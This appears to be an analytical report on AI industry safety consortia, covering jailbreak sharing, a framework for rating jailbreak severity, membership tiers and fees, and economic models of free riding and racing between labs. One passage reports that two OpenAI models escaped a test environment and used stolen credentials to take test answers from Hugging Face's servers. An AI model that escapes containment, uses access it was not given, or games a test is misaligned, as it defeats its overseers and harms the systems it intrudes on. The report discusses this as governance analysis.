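Jailbreaks are the clearest case in which sharing helps everyone. An attacker who fails against one model can try the same trick on another, so a warning from one lab can protect the users of all six and help each lab avoid a scandal. The public also has a strong interest in labs warning each other about dangerous capabilities, but a lab that does so reveals how powerful its unreleased model is, perhaps months before launch. Labs will therefore probably share least about these capabilities. The Forum reported in February that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but none of its examples was a finding about a dangerous capability.

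The Forum makes some of its work public, and by the summer of 2026 it had published five technical reports and 18 shorter briefs. In November it released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a common method for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and invited comments until 21 December. An assessor scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of attacks it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

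Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the first measure matters most, and that a jailbreak scores zero on it if it offers nothing beyond what existing tools and models can already do. As AI improves, a jailbreak that scores high in 2026 might therefore score zero in 2028, even if an attacker could do the same damage with it. This makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix first, but it is less reassuring as a measure of how safe a model is. The companies whose models the framework would grade also helped to write it. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which would make it harder for a lab to understate the severity of its own flaws.

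The AI Safety Fund pays for research that others can use. The Forum's four founders set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic donors, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, and it has $12 million. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio build a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with virus experiments. Regulators, academics and the labs' own safety teams can use the test.

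The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first. The Forum took over when the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Members' representatives now oversee the organisation that awards the grants, some of which fund research on risks that members' own products create.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with about 30 founding companies, though reports differ on the exact number. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, including BlackRock, Visa and Intel, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum.

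The launch followed a security breach that July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis it needed, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI then disclosed that two of its own models had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers. The Alliance's stated mission is to give defenders open tools they can trust and control.

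Members contribute software, and nobody has reported an entry test like the Forum's. Microsoft supplied PyRIT, a toolkit for identifying risks in AI systems, and the security company Okta supplied a way for AI agents to prove their identity. Because the tools are open, non-members can use them too. That is good for security, but it leaves members with few exclusive benefits.

SAFE, the Alliance's proposed incident exchange, would add a benefit closer to the Forum's. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and one of these companies had recently been the victim of an AI incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes SAFE's approach as shared learning instead of blame or enforcement. The draft would prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings and would treat open and proprietary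 systems alike.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that ordinary systems for reporting software flaws do not suit AI agents, because when an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no faulty code to patch. He expected reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails does not make the news.

SAFE's promise not to blame anyone should bring in more reports, especially of near misses, but it also means that SAFE itself would do nothing to a company that repeatedly caused incidents. Existing legal duties would still apply, so a victim notified through SAFE could complain or sue. The Forum describes no duty to notify victims in its own agreement, under which members notify only each other. SAFE's greater weakness is that the companies behind that summer's best-known incidents are outside the Alliance. They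 belong to the Forum, whose list of publications includes no statement about those incidents.

### Small and selective, or large and open

A small group is less likely to leak what its members share. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation receiving a finding has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If a Forum member shares a jailbreak with the five other members, the chance of a leak is about 5%. If a member of a 120-strong alliance shares one with the other 119, the chance is about 70%. Under SAFE, most members need to see only the recommendations drawn from the raw reports, but a general recommendation is less useful to an engineer than a working example of the attack.

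Selective entry also means that the Forum's members have similar things to offer each other. In a larger body, many members would receive more than they contributed, but a bank or software company that uses AI agents every day will still see failures that never occur in a lab's own tests. The Forum's rules exclude such companies unless they can deploy frontier models at scale. Smaller developers may never hear of a jailbreak that all six members have fixed, which may leave their users exposed to it.

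Easy entry makes fast growth possible. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes common standards for AI agents, reported 305 members less than a year after its launch in December 2025. Recent recruits include the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. A body this broad can't easily use the Forum's criteria, because it would make little sense to assess most such organisations on whether safety reviews can delay a frontier model.

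Expulsion would have larger effects in the Forum than in the Alliance. A company expelled from the Forum would lose information that it could not easily get elsewhere, so the threat of expulsion might influence members. But the other five members would lose that company's warnings and perhaps a sixth of the budget. Losing one of its 120 companies would make little difference to the Alliance, and the expelled company would lose little because it could go on using the same open tools.

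The Forum now plans to pilot information sharing with frontier companies that are not members. The pilot could spread warnings to more of the labs that need them, but those labs would also get the Forum's most valuable benefit without passing its safety tests or, perhaps, paying its fee.

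## What do membership tiers cost, and what does each tier buy?

The Partnership on AI has a single class of partner, and every Frontier Model Forum member appoints one director. Most other consortia that charge dues sell several membership tiers, each with its own price, rights and duties. Prices range from nothing to $350,000 a year.

### What a tier can include

A vote is the most valuable thing a consortium can sell, and its value depends on what it decides. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a technical standard for recording where an image, video or sound file came from and how it has been edited. It offers three levels of membership (C2PA, 2025). Contributors can join working groups and propose text, but cannot vote to settle disagreements. General members can vote in the working groups that draft the standard. Steering members can also vote there, and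 only they can approve the final text and control the budget.

Members usually get the more important votes through a seat on a governing body. At the Agentic AI Foundation, each Platinum member has a guaranteed board seat, while Gold members may only nominate candidates for a seat they share. Working groups are cheaper to enter because consortia need people to write the documents. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), hosted by the standards organisation OASIS Open, lets any developer take part in its technical work for free. According to CoSAI's *Join Us*, those who pay dues approve the resulting specifications and decide whether to send them to bodies such as ISO.

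Some tiers include access to unpublished work. In January 2026 the AI Alliance gave every paying member early access to research, but promised only the top tier a chance to review and comment on it. In April the Agentic AI Foundation was offering Gold members early access to "conformance programs", which test whether a product follows a standard. A company that sees such a test early can fix its product before competitors know what the test measures.

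Membership can also include training and publicity. A Platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation gets 100 education vouchers and may submit up to six blog posts a year, while a Gold member gets 50 vouchers and four posts. These benefits can't account for much of a six-figure price. Some consortia also let members use their logo, which shows only that they joined, or apply for a badge, which is supposed to show that someone checked them. The Responsible AI Institute, an American non-profit that helps companies govern their use of AI, sells memberships that let companies pursue such badges.

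### Published prices

The table covers six bodies, with prices in US dollars per year. The Agentic AI Foundation's prices are for companies that already belong to its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation.

| Body | Cheapest way in | Middle tiers | Top tier | What the top tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Community: free | $1,250, $15,000 or $50,000, mainly by size (January 2026) | Anchor: $75,000, by invitation (January 2026) | Seat on the programme steering committee |
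| Responsible AI Institute | Individuals: free | Standard and Large Enterprise: no published price | Strategic Partner: no published price | Checks on many AI agents; right to chair working groups |
| AI Verify Foundation | General: no published price | None | Premier: no published price | All the votes |
| CoSAI | Technical work: free | $1,300 to $31,500 | Premier: $70,000 | Not specified |
| C2PA | Contributor: free | General: $5,000 | Steering: $35,000, by invitation | Seat on the committee that approves the standard |
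| Agentic AI Foundation | Associate: free for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | Silver: $5,000 to $75,000; Gold: $200,000 | Platinum: $350,000, limited to eight members and no longer available | Guaranteed board seat |

The AI Alliance's prices are the least certain. By July 2026 its trade association had replaced the tiers in the table with Platinum, Gold, Silver and a class for start-ups and small businesses, and its new schedule lists no prices. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee, and Gold members can vote for the policy committee. The last price the AI Alliance published was the $75,000 anchor fee, so a company that applies now may pay a different amount.

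C2PA raised the fee for its top tier, Steering, from $27,000 in mid-2025 to $35,000 in October 2025, an increase of about 30%. The new price comes from a copy of C2PA's revised contract, Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), on an unofficial site. The General fee stayed at $5,000.

C2PA's Steering and General members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, so C2PA's listed price is only part of what they pay. The Agentic AI Foundation has the same requirement and publishes combined prices, which show that Linux Foundation membership adds $5,000 a year for a company with fewer than 100 employees and $20,000 for one with 5,000 or more. A small company that belongs to neither organization would probably pay about $10,000 to become a General member of C2PA, twice the advertised fee.

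CoSAI publishes one list of benefits for all paying members, including a board seat with one vote per organisation. If all paying members get the same benefits, a company with 2,000 employees that chooses Premier pays $38,500 more than it needs to and gets no additional vote. The extra money may buy prominence, or CoSAI's detailed rules may give Premier members rights that are not on its price list.

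### Full partners and preferred partners

"Full partner" and "preferred partner" are useful names for two types of membership, though no AI governance network appears to use both as formal tiers. A full partner votes on the budget, the rules or the text of a standard. A preferred partner usually gets commercial benefits, such as a logo on a website, a speaking slot or introductions to customers, but has no vote.

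In spring 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* listed "full voting rights" on key governance and policy decisions as a benefit of Platinum membership. Similarly, *Become a Member* from IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, lists full voting rights for Voting Members, who pay EUR 5,170 a year, and limited voting rights for Associates.

Global AI Community's *Partner with us* describes the preferred type without naming it. Sponsors of this network of local AI groups get logo placement, agreed publicity and chances to offer products to its members, but they may not influence its editorial decisions or how local chapters govern themselves.

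The Alliance, an American association for home care providers, sells a "Preferred Partner" tier for $50,000 on top of ordinary dues. Its *Enhanced Business Partner Membership* lists this as the third of four enhanced levels, below "Pinnacle" at $100,000 and "Premier" at $75,000. It does not include the quarterly briefings that the two higher levels get, so a company offered "preferred" status should ask how many levels are above it.

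Strategic Partners of the Responsible AI Institute are a mixture of the two types. They get "personalized" market visibility, as preferred partners do. They can also chair and sponsor working groups and, in the words of the institute's *Make Your AI Governance Defensible*, "influence sector-specific governance". A chair without a vote on the board can still shape a document considerably by choosing what the group discusses and who drafts the document.

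Even a top-tier member may have less power than its title suggests. The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, which develops open-source tools for testing AI, gives each Premier Member one vote on its Governing Committee and General Members none. But its charter states that neither Premier nor General Members are members of the foundation under company law. Their rights come from contracts, and the committee's main job is to provide "guidance" on strategy and products.

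### What losing one large member does to a budget

Suppose a consortium has five members that pay $75,000 a year and forty that pay $5,000. The five pay $375,000 of the $575,000 total, so 11% of the members supply 65% of the money.

If one of the five large members leaves, income falls by 13%, to $500,000. The consortium would need 15 new small members to replace that income, and recruiting them would take staff time that is now harder to fund. If a second large member leaves, income falls to $425,000, 26% below its original level. Large members may well leave together, because a rule that one of them finds intolerable probably annoys the others. This dependence on large members is one reason it is hard to expel one.

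A flat fee would spread the risk. Each of the 45 members would have to pay about $12,800 to raise the same sum, and losing any one of them would cost the consortium only 2% of that. But the forty small members would pay two and a half times as much as before, and many would leave.

In November 2026 C2PA listed 11 Steering members, 37 General members and more than 300 Contributors. At list prices the Steering members would pay $385,000 and the General members $185,000, so Steering members would supply 68% of the $570,000 total. The real total is probably lower, because C2PA charges non-profits less. The Linux Foundation keeps 9% of the first million dollars to cover administration, which at list prices would be about $51,000, more than any single member pays.

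Losing one Steering member would cost C2PA about 6% of its dues, half the share lost in the invented case, because it has 11 large payers instead of five. A consortium can therefore reduce its dependence on any one company by selling more places in its top tier at a lower price, but more companies then have to agree on everything.

### Does paying more produce a better consortium?

Supporters of paid tiers argue that standards need money as well as volunteers. CoSAI spends its dues on technical administration, intellectual property management, outreach and events. Few engineers would volunteer for most of that work, and the participants who don't pay depend on it.

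Dues provide a steady income, but only for about a year at a time. C2PA's fees are non-refundable, but members can decline to renew, and some have changed tiers. The Joint Development Foundation, C2PA's legal home within the Linux Foundation, recorded six initial Steering Committee members: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. Arm is now a General member, and Intel is a Contributor, which pays nothing. In July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced TikTok's upgrade from General to Steering, a move that costs $30,000 a year at list prices.

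Supporters also argue that tiers give seats to the organisations that do the work, but this argument is weaker because a paid seat goes to whoever pays for it. Developers who take part in CoSAI for free could write most of a specification and still have no vote on approving it. The AI Alliance's free Community comes closer to rewarding work, since it asks members to contribute time, talent or other resources instead of money.

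C2PA combines the two approaches. Under its revised contract, a paying member at the Steering or General tier normally counts as an active voter only if it has taken part in the past three months, such as by attending a meeting, voting or proposing a contribution. Contributor members don't get a vote, however active they are.

### Buying influence

Critics of paid tiers worry that they let rich companies buy the rules they want. That risk depends on what members vote on and who else can vote. C2PA's Steering Committee tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs 75% of its active voters. If all 11 members are active, nine must agree, so no company can pass a change alone, but any three can block one. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok hold seven of the 11 seats. Most of them offer tools that generate images or video, and several run platforms that would have to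 display the labels. Witness, a human rights group that works with video, is a General member, and the Partnership on AI is a Contributor. Both can argue for a stricter standard in a working group, but neither can vote when the committee decides whether to publish it.

These companies must also put the standard into their products, so a committee without them might write an excellent standard that nobody uses. That is a good reason to give them seats, but it doesn't justify giving them a majority.

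The AI Alliance's trade association is more openly partisan. It was created to promote open-source AI, and it says it will spend dues on a publicity campaign, explainers, education for Congress and federal agencies, and a policy framework. It warns that regulation could "significantly block" open-source models. Platinum members are therefore paying for a say in a lobbying strategy. This is legitimate for a trade association, but it is relevant to anyone reading a safety document that carries the Alliance's name.

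Money can also create influence outside membership tiers. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) develops guidance on the responsible use of AI in medicine. Its founding health systems, including Duke, the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. One start-up told the publication that some young companies share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are not public, but if CHAI's income rises with a start-up's sales, it has a financial reason to favor that start-up's product, which it would not have with a fixed fee, even a large one.

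Consortia already use several safeguards against purchased influence. One is to reserve seats for organisations that pay less. The Partnership on AI reserves half its board for non-profits, and the Agentic AI Foundation gives Gold members a shared seat, though they still pay $200,000 a year. Another is to limit how much any one member can buy. The Agentic AI Foundation caps Platinum at eight members, and C2PA counts a company and all its affiliates as one voter, so a conglomerate can't gain extra votes by enrolling its subsidiaries.

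The Joint Development Foundation's standard contract offers two ways to fill a steering committee. Each Steering member can appoint someone, or the committee can nominate people from any membership class, including classes that pay nothing. C2PA chose the first option in its 2025 contract. Under the second, the committee could have given Witness a seat without charging it $35,000.

The AI Verify Foundation shows why such safeguards need to be in place from the beginning. Its charter can be changed if two-thirds of the Premier Members' representatives approve. General Members have no vote, so they can't amend the charter to give themselves one. The committee's chair may appoint additional representatives, who could come from smaller organisations, but these appointees can't vote either.

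### Are small organisations priced out?

Small organisations can usually afford to take part but often can't afford a vote. C2PA and CoSAI let anyone contribute for free, and a university can join the Agentic AI Foundation for free, but without a vote or board seat. Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than the fee. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and spends four hours a week on a working group, a year's participation costs about $20,000, four times C2PA's General fee.

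Many consortia use sliding fees to make voting affordable. CoSAI charges $2,600 to a company with fewer than ten employees and $31,500 to one with 2,000 or more. New Zealand's AI Forum bases its fees on revenue, with a maximum of $17,500 for companies that take in more than $75 million a year. The Agentic AI Foundation bases its fees on the total headcount of the ultimate parent company, so a large company can't pay less by joining through a small subsidiary. Revenue is probably the fairer measure for AI companies, because a lab with a few hundred staff can be worth billions.

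Discounts can also exclude organisations that need them. CoSAI's lowest rate, $1,300, is for non-profit trade associations, academic bodies, local governments and national agencies from developing economies. Read literally, that list leaves out a charity that campaigns on AI safety, which would pay by headcount like a company. In 2024, CHAI proposed basing its dues tiers on whether an organisation makes a profit, so that bodies of all types and sizes could join.

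### Selling badges

Selling a verification badge creates a sharper conflict of interest than selling a consortium seat, because customers and regulators may rely on the badge. The Responsible AI Institute is the clearest case among the six bodies. It describes itself as both "the standard-setter and the verifier", and it verifies only members, so the organisations it assesses also pay it. Its highest tier covers checks on several AI agents, while the middle tier covers up to two, according to its FAQ.

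The Responsible AI Institute has a stake in keeping its members, and a company that fails its assessment has less reason to renew. *Build AI governance with independent support* says that the institute has no commercial stake in its members' AI systems, which may well be true.

Suppose 100 companies apply for a badge and 60 of them govern their AI well. A strict assessor passes 57 of the good companies and four of the bad ones, so 93% of its badge holders deserve the badge. A lenient assessor passes the same 57 good companies and 24 of the bad ones, so only 70% deserve it. Customers learn little from the lenient assessor's badge, since 60% of all applicants were good. But the lenient assessor has 20 more satisfied members and will probably earn more until customers notice.

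The Responsible AI Institute's badges require a fee and an assessment, and the process includes training and a review of the company's governance programme. The institute's *Verification Badges* explains that it can revoke a badge if an organisation stops meeting the standard, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. The institute also ties its controls to outside standards such as ISO's, which makes it harder to quietly weaken its requirements. There is no evidence that the institute is lenient, but it doesn't publish failure or revocation rates alongside these rules, so customers can't tell how strict it is.

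The way the institute markets its badges adds to the concern. When it launched them, the Responsible AI Institute (2025) listed "demonstrated market leadership" among the benefits, although a company could meet every control without leading any market. By December 2026 the institute was stressing that it issues "badges, not certifications" and is not a compliance auditor, but its explanation of the badges still used the word "certification" throughout. Members may show the badges in bids for contracts, and a procurement officer is unlikely to know the difference between a badge and a certification.

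The institute also licenses parts of TrustX, its scheme for checking AI agents, to Partner-tier members such as consultancies, which can then sell governance work to their own clients under the institute's standard. In August 2026 this service was on sale, while a version in which the institute reviews and confirms each job was still in development.

The usual remedy is to have one body write the standard and an unconnected auditor apply it. The Appia Foundation, described earlier, plans to write criteria for auditors to use. This separation doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the company still picks and pays its auditor, but a failed audit no longer directly costs the consortium money. A consortium that keeps both jobs could charge the same fee whether the applicant passes or fails, open the assessment to non-members, and publish the number of failures.

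Consortia also need a rule for their logos, because people can mistake a logo for a certification badge. CoSAI encourages members to put its logo on their marketing material to show their "leadership position", and any company that pays its dues can do so. NIST requires members of its consortium to state that NIST does not endorse their products, and a fee-charging consortium could require the same statement alongside its logo.

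## Why do companies join, and why might they break the rules once inside?

A company can benefit from a safety standard without joining the consortium that writes it. The members' careful conduct may lead people to trust the whole AI industry more, including firms that contributed nothing. A member can also benefit from a standard without following it, as long as the other members do and nobody checks. Both are forms of free riding, which economists have studied since the 1960s.

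### Shared interests and group size

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an aim will often fail to pursue it, even if all of them would gain. Each person bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only a fraction of the benefit, and they share in what others achieve whether they help or not. Olson's remedy was the "selective incentive", a reward or punishment that depends on what each member contributes, such as a threat report that only paying members receive or a fine for breaking a rule.

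Olson expected the outcome to depend on the size of the group. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost alone. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, so it does not act without selective incentives. In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay the whole cost alone, but the others notice when one stops contributing. Olson thought such a group might succeed or fail, and that theory could not determine which.

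Suppose six labs want a shared test for dangerous capabilities that costs 12 to build. If the test is worth 3 to each lab, it is worth 18 to all six, but no lab will build it alone. They may agree to pay 2 each, or each may wait for the others to pay. If one lab has much more to lose from an accident and values the test at 15, it will build the test alone and the other five can use it for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

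The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so it looks like what Olson called an intermediate group. The other members would notice if one stopped paying its dues, but they would find it much harder to tell if one quietly shortened its safety testing. Because Olson defined noticeability by what members actually know about each other, the same six firms can behave like a small group over dues and like a large one over safety.

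### From swimming pools to safety standards

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, studied goods that a limited group can share, such as a swimming pool. Suppose a pool costs 1,200 a year to run. Ten members pay 120 each. An eleventh would cut each member's bill to about 109 but make the pool more crowded. The members should admit newcomers until the harm to each of them from extra crowding equals the benefit of a lower bill. For this to work, the club must be able to keep out people who don't pay.

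In a consortium that shares secrets, the equivalent of crowding is the growing risk of a leak, which helps explain why the Forum is small. Buchanan was also more hopeful than Olson about small groups. According to *James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021), he thought people in small groups adapt to each other's behaviour and may follow the rules they would like everyone to follow, while people in large groups treat others' behaviour as something they cannot influence.

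*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) applied the idea of a club to voluntary environmental programmes. Its main case was ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. Members of Buchanan's clubs pay a fee to use a pool, whereas a factory that joins ISO 14001 mostly contributes by following the standard, and it shares the standard's good name in return. Setting up the required management system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Customers and regulators can't see most of what happens inside a factory, so they may use certification as evidence of care.

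Potoski and Prakash found fair support for the theory when they tested it on about 3,700 American facilities. They estimated that joining ISO 14001 cut the time a facility spent in breach of clean air rules by about 25 days a year. The estimate depends on a statistical correction, because facilities choose whether to join and the ones that do may differ from the rest. They suspected that outside audits discouraged deliberate cheating, but did not test that separately. The facilities also already faced legal limits and government inspections, an advantage that a voluntary AI standard may lack.

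### What a company gets by joining

Club theory emphasises reputation as a benefit of joining, but members don't gain it automatically. Potoski and Prakash (2013) point out in *Green Clubs* that outsiders may punish a firm for staying out of a programme without rewarding it for joining. If business customers came to expect every serious lab to belong to the Forum, membership would protect a lab from awkward questions without winning it any sales, and the lab would have little reason to do more than the minimum.

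A company may also join to influence the rules. A lab that helps write a testing standard can argue against requirements that would delay its own products, and it avoids having to follow a standard its rivals wrote. Influence tends to go to the largest contributors. Olson reported that about 0.8% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers, an American lobby group, had held 63% of its directorships. But a company that dislikes a standard can help set up a competing one. Forestry companies did so after environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council, and according to Potoski and Prakash the two sides have disagreed over the industry's version ever since.

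Shared information is a more dependable reason to join, because a consortium can withhold it from outsiders. Olson's example was the American Medical Association. A doctor could benefit from its lobbying without joining, but members got help defending malpractice suits, technical journals and conferences. Olson concluded that the association's political power was a by-product of these services. He thought American professors lacked a comparable lobby because separate learned societies ran their journals and conferences.

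The Forum's exchange of jailbreaks and threat reports also gives a lab a good reason to join and keep paying, but not necessarily a reason to follow the rules. If every member gets the reports however it behaves, the Forum can't use them to discipline members.

An industry may also set up a consortium to head off legislation. Potoski and Prakash describe this as one of the main explanations for voluntary programmes, since a credible promise of self-regulation can reduce the demand for new laws. This motive explains why an industry wants a consortium better than why any one firm would join, because firms that stay out also benefit if no law passes. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, makes a similar point about the benefits of lobbying.

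There are few enough frontier labs to weaken this objection. Legislators might not take a safety body seriously if one of the three largest labs refused to join, so each of those labs may feel that the body's credibility depends on its own membership. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) cites a similar theoretical result. Some firms will join, even though others free ride, if membership costs them less than the regulation they would otherwise face.

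### Who joins a weak standard?

If a consortium doesn't check its members, the firms with the worst records may have the most to gain from joining. Suppose the paperwork costs 3. A careful lab already has a good name, so the consortium's logo is worth only 2 to it, and it stays out. A careless lab with a poor reputation values the logo at 8, so it joins and ignores the rules. This adverse selection gets worse as outsiders learn what kind of firm the logo attracts.

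Enforcement can reverse the result. If the careless lab had to spend 12 to meet the standard, joining would cost it 15 in all, and it would stay out. The logo would then be evidence of care, so it might be worth 6 to the careful lab, enough to cover the paperwork.

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 to look for adverse selection, in which poor performers are the most likely to join. Potoski and Prakash summarise the work as finding that some programmes attract environmental leaders and others attract laggards. Lenox argued from his research into the chemical industry that programmes without explicit penalties are likely to suffer from both adverse selection and moral hazard, in which members take less care once the programme's good name protects them.

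Potoski and Prakash note that laggards have more room to improve than leaders, so a programme may do more good by recruiting them, if it changes their behaviour. A strict standard, however, may attract only firms that already meet it.

AI consortia differ in how exposed they are to adverse selection. The Forum's admission criteria should deter a lab with no interest in safety, but a body that lets any company use its logo in return for dues has no such protection. The companies behind the best-known models were among the first to join the Forum, so there is little sign that it attracted only firms seeking a better reputation. The greater danger for the Forum is that reputable members may cut corners after joining.

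### Six members and one standard

Suppose a consortium has six members and one safety standard, such as a long test before each release. A member that quietly skips the test saves 10. Each member that skips it adds five percentage points to the chance of a scandal, and a scandal costs every member 100, whoever caused it.

Skipping therefore saves the firm 10 and costs it 5 in expected scandal losses (5% of 100), for a net gain of 5. But it costs the six members 30 in total, so the group is worse off by 20 even after counting the firm's savings.

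| | One member skips | All six skip |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for each member that skips | 10 | 10 |
| Expected scandal cost for each member | 5 | 30 |
| Net result for each member that skips | +5 | −20 |
| Net result for the whole group | −20 | −120 |

Each member does better by skipping the standard, whatever the others do. If the other five all skip, for example, a member that follows the standard loses 25, while one that skips loses 20. But if all six reason this way, each ends up 20 worse off than if all had complied. This can happen even if none of them is reckless or dishonest by the standards of ordinary business.

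A penalty deters a member from skipping the test only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain of 5. If the consortium catches a quarter of the members that skip, a penalty of 20 has an expected value of 5, so the penalty must be above 20 to deter. If it caught half, the penalty would have to exceed 10, and if it caught one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 50. Better detection can therefore allow smaller penalties.

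The example assumes that firms care only about expected money, that they decide once, that each additional offender adds the same risk, and that a scandal hurts all six equally. The last assumption matters most. If outsiders could tell who was to blame, a scandal might cost the offender 300 and the other members 100 each. Skipping would then cost the firm 15 to save 10, so it would follow the standard without any penalty. Lenox argues more generally that firms would have good reason to behave well on their own if outsiders could judge each one accurately. Public information about each lab's conduct may therefore reduce the need for a penalty.

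Companies also break rules without calculating whether it benefits them. Potoski and Prakash mention firms that lack the staff or knowledge to meet a standard, a problem more common among small firms. If a company didn't understand a rule, training or clearer wording would help more than a fine. Frontier labs can afford the staff, but a product team working to a deadline may still misread a testing requirement.

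### Why the threat of expulsion can be empty

Expulsion seems to be the natural punishment for a club, but the threat doesn't deter a member that knows the others would lose more by expelling it than by keeping it. Suppose the consortium catches one of its six members skipping the test. If the others keep it and it goes on skipping, each of them can expect to lose 5 a year from scandals. If they expel it, each loses 8, because the consortium gives up the offender's dues and the standing it gets from having a well-known lab as a member. They will therefore keep it, and the offender can work this out in advance.

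Expulsion may not even spare the other members the loss of 5. If the public blames "the AI companies" for a scandal rather than the members of a particular body, the expelled lab can keep skipping the test and harming everyone. The others would then have given up 8 without preventing the damage.

A consortium also loses more by expelling a large member than a small one. In the example, each member loses 5 no matter which firm breaks the rules, so the other five members might expel a small company but forgive a large one for the same breach.

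Expelling a member also carries legal risk, because the expelled company could argue that its competitors had conspired to shut it out. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Robert Pitofsky supported well-intended self-regulation but warned that courts would not accept it as a cover for excluding innovative rivals. Nash also observes that a trade association risks alienating its members when it polices them, so the remaining five may worry about being expelled next.

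Lenox notes that a firm in a voluntary programme can also escape punishment by leaving. A consortium therefore can't collect a fine larger than the value of membership to the offender. If the Forum's reports and reputation were worth 15 to a lab, it would resign rather than pay a fine of 21, and losing 15 isn't enough to deter it when the chance of detection is one in four. FINRA's members can't escape punishment this way.

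The result changes if tolerating one offender encourages others. If keeping the lab led one more member to skip the test, each member that still complied would lose 10 a year, more than the 8 it would lose by expelling the lab, so the threat of expulsion would become credible. Members are therefore more likely to expel an offender if its breach is public, because others are more likely to copy a breach they know about.

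### What a race between labs adds

Besides saving money, skipping the test may help a lab launch first. Suppose that skipping adds ten percentage points to a lab's chance of launching first, and that being first is worth 200. This adds 20 to the lab's expected net gain, raising it from 5 to 25. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 100 instead of 20 to deter skipping.

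Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more extreme race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams with different levels of skill compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, there is a 60% chance that all goes well and a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

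The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. A team with zero enmity is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so its safety level is 0.6, which gives it a 60% chance of a safe win. The second team values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own, so holding back is worth 0.3 to it. It could overtake only by dropping its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of a safe win, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking. If enmity were 1, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.3, and the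 chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 70%.

More competitors raise the risk of disaster, because the leader's advantage tends to shrink. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is one-third with two teams and one-seventh with six. At maximum enmity, this smaller lead raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 86%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can increase the danger. With two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both skill levels. This is a problem for a consortium that encourages members to report new capabilities, since rivals may learn from each report how close the race is. Sharing jailbreaks should carry less of this risk because they reveal much less about who is ahead.

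These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and no regulator, and it assumes that a team can always go faster by being less safe. Real labs release many models, and a careless release can lose customers. The model is most relevant if a lab's leaders believe that the first company to reach some level of AI will keep its lead permanently. Leaders who believe this have a strong reason to break a promise when keeping it matters most.

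### Labs that never join

Every rule that slows members down helps labs outside the consortium. In the six-member example, each firm is 20 better off if all six follow the standard than if all six skip it. But if following it also lets outside labs take more than 20 in sales from each firm, the six are better off with no standard, even if they trust each other completely.

Olson's distinction between "inclusive" and "exclusive" groups explains why outsiders matter more for some purposes than others. An inclusive group, such as a lobby, welcomes new members because they share the cost without reducing the others' benefits. In an exclusive group, such as companies that agree to limit production, members want few competitors in the market but need nearly all the existing ones to cooperate. A firm that stays out gains at the others' expense, and it can demand a lot in return for joining.

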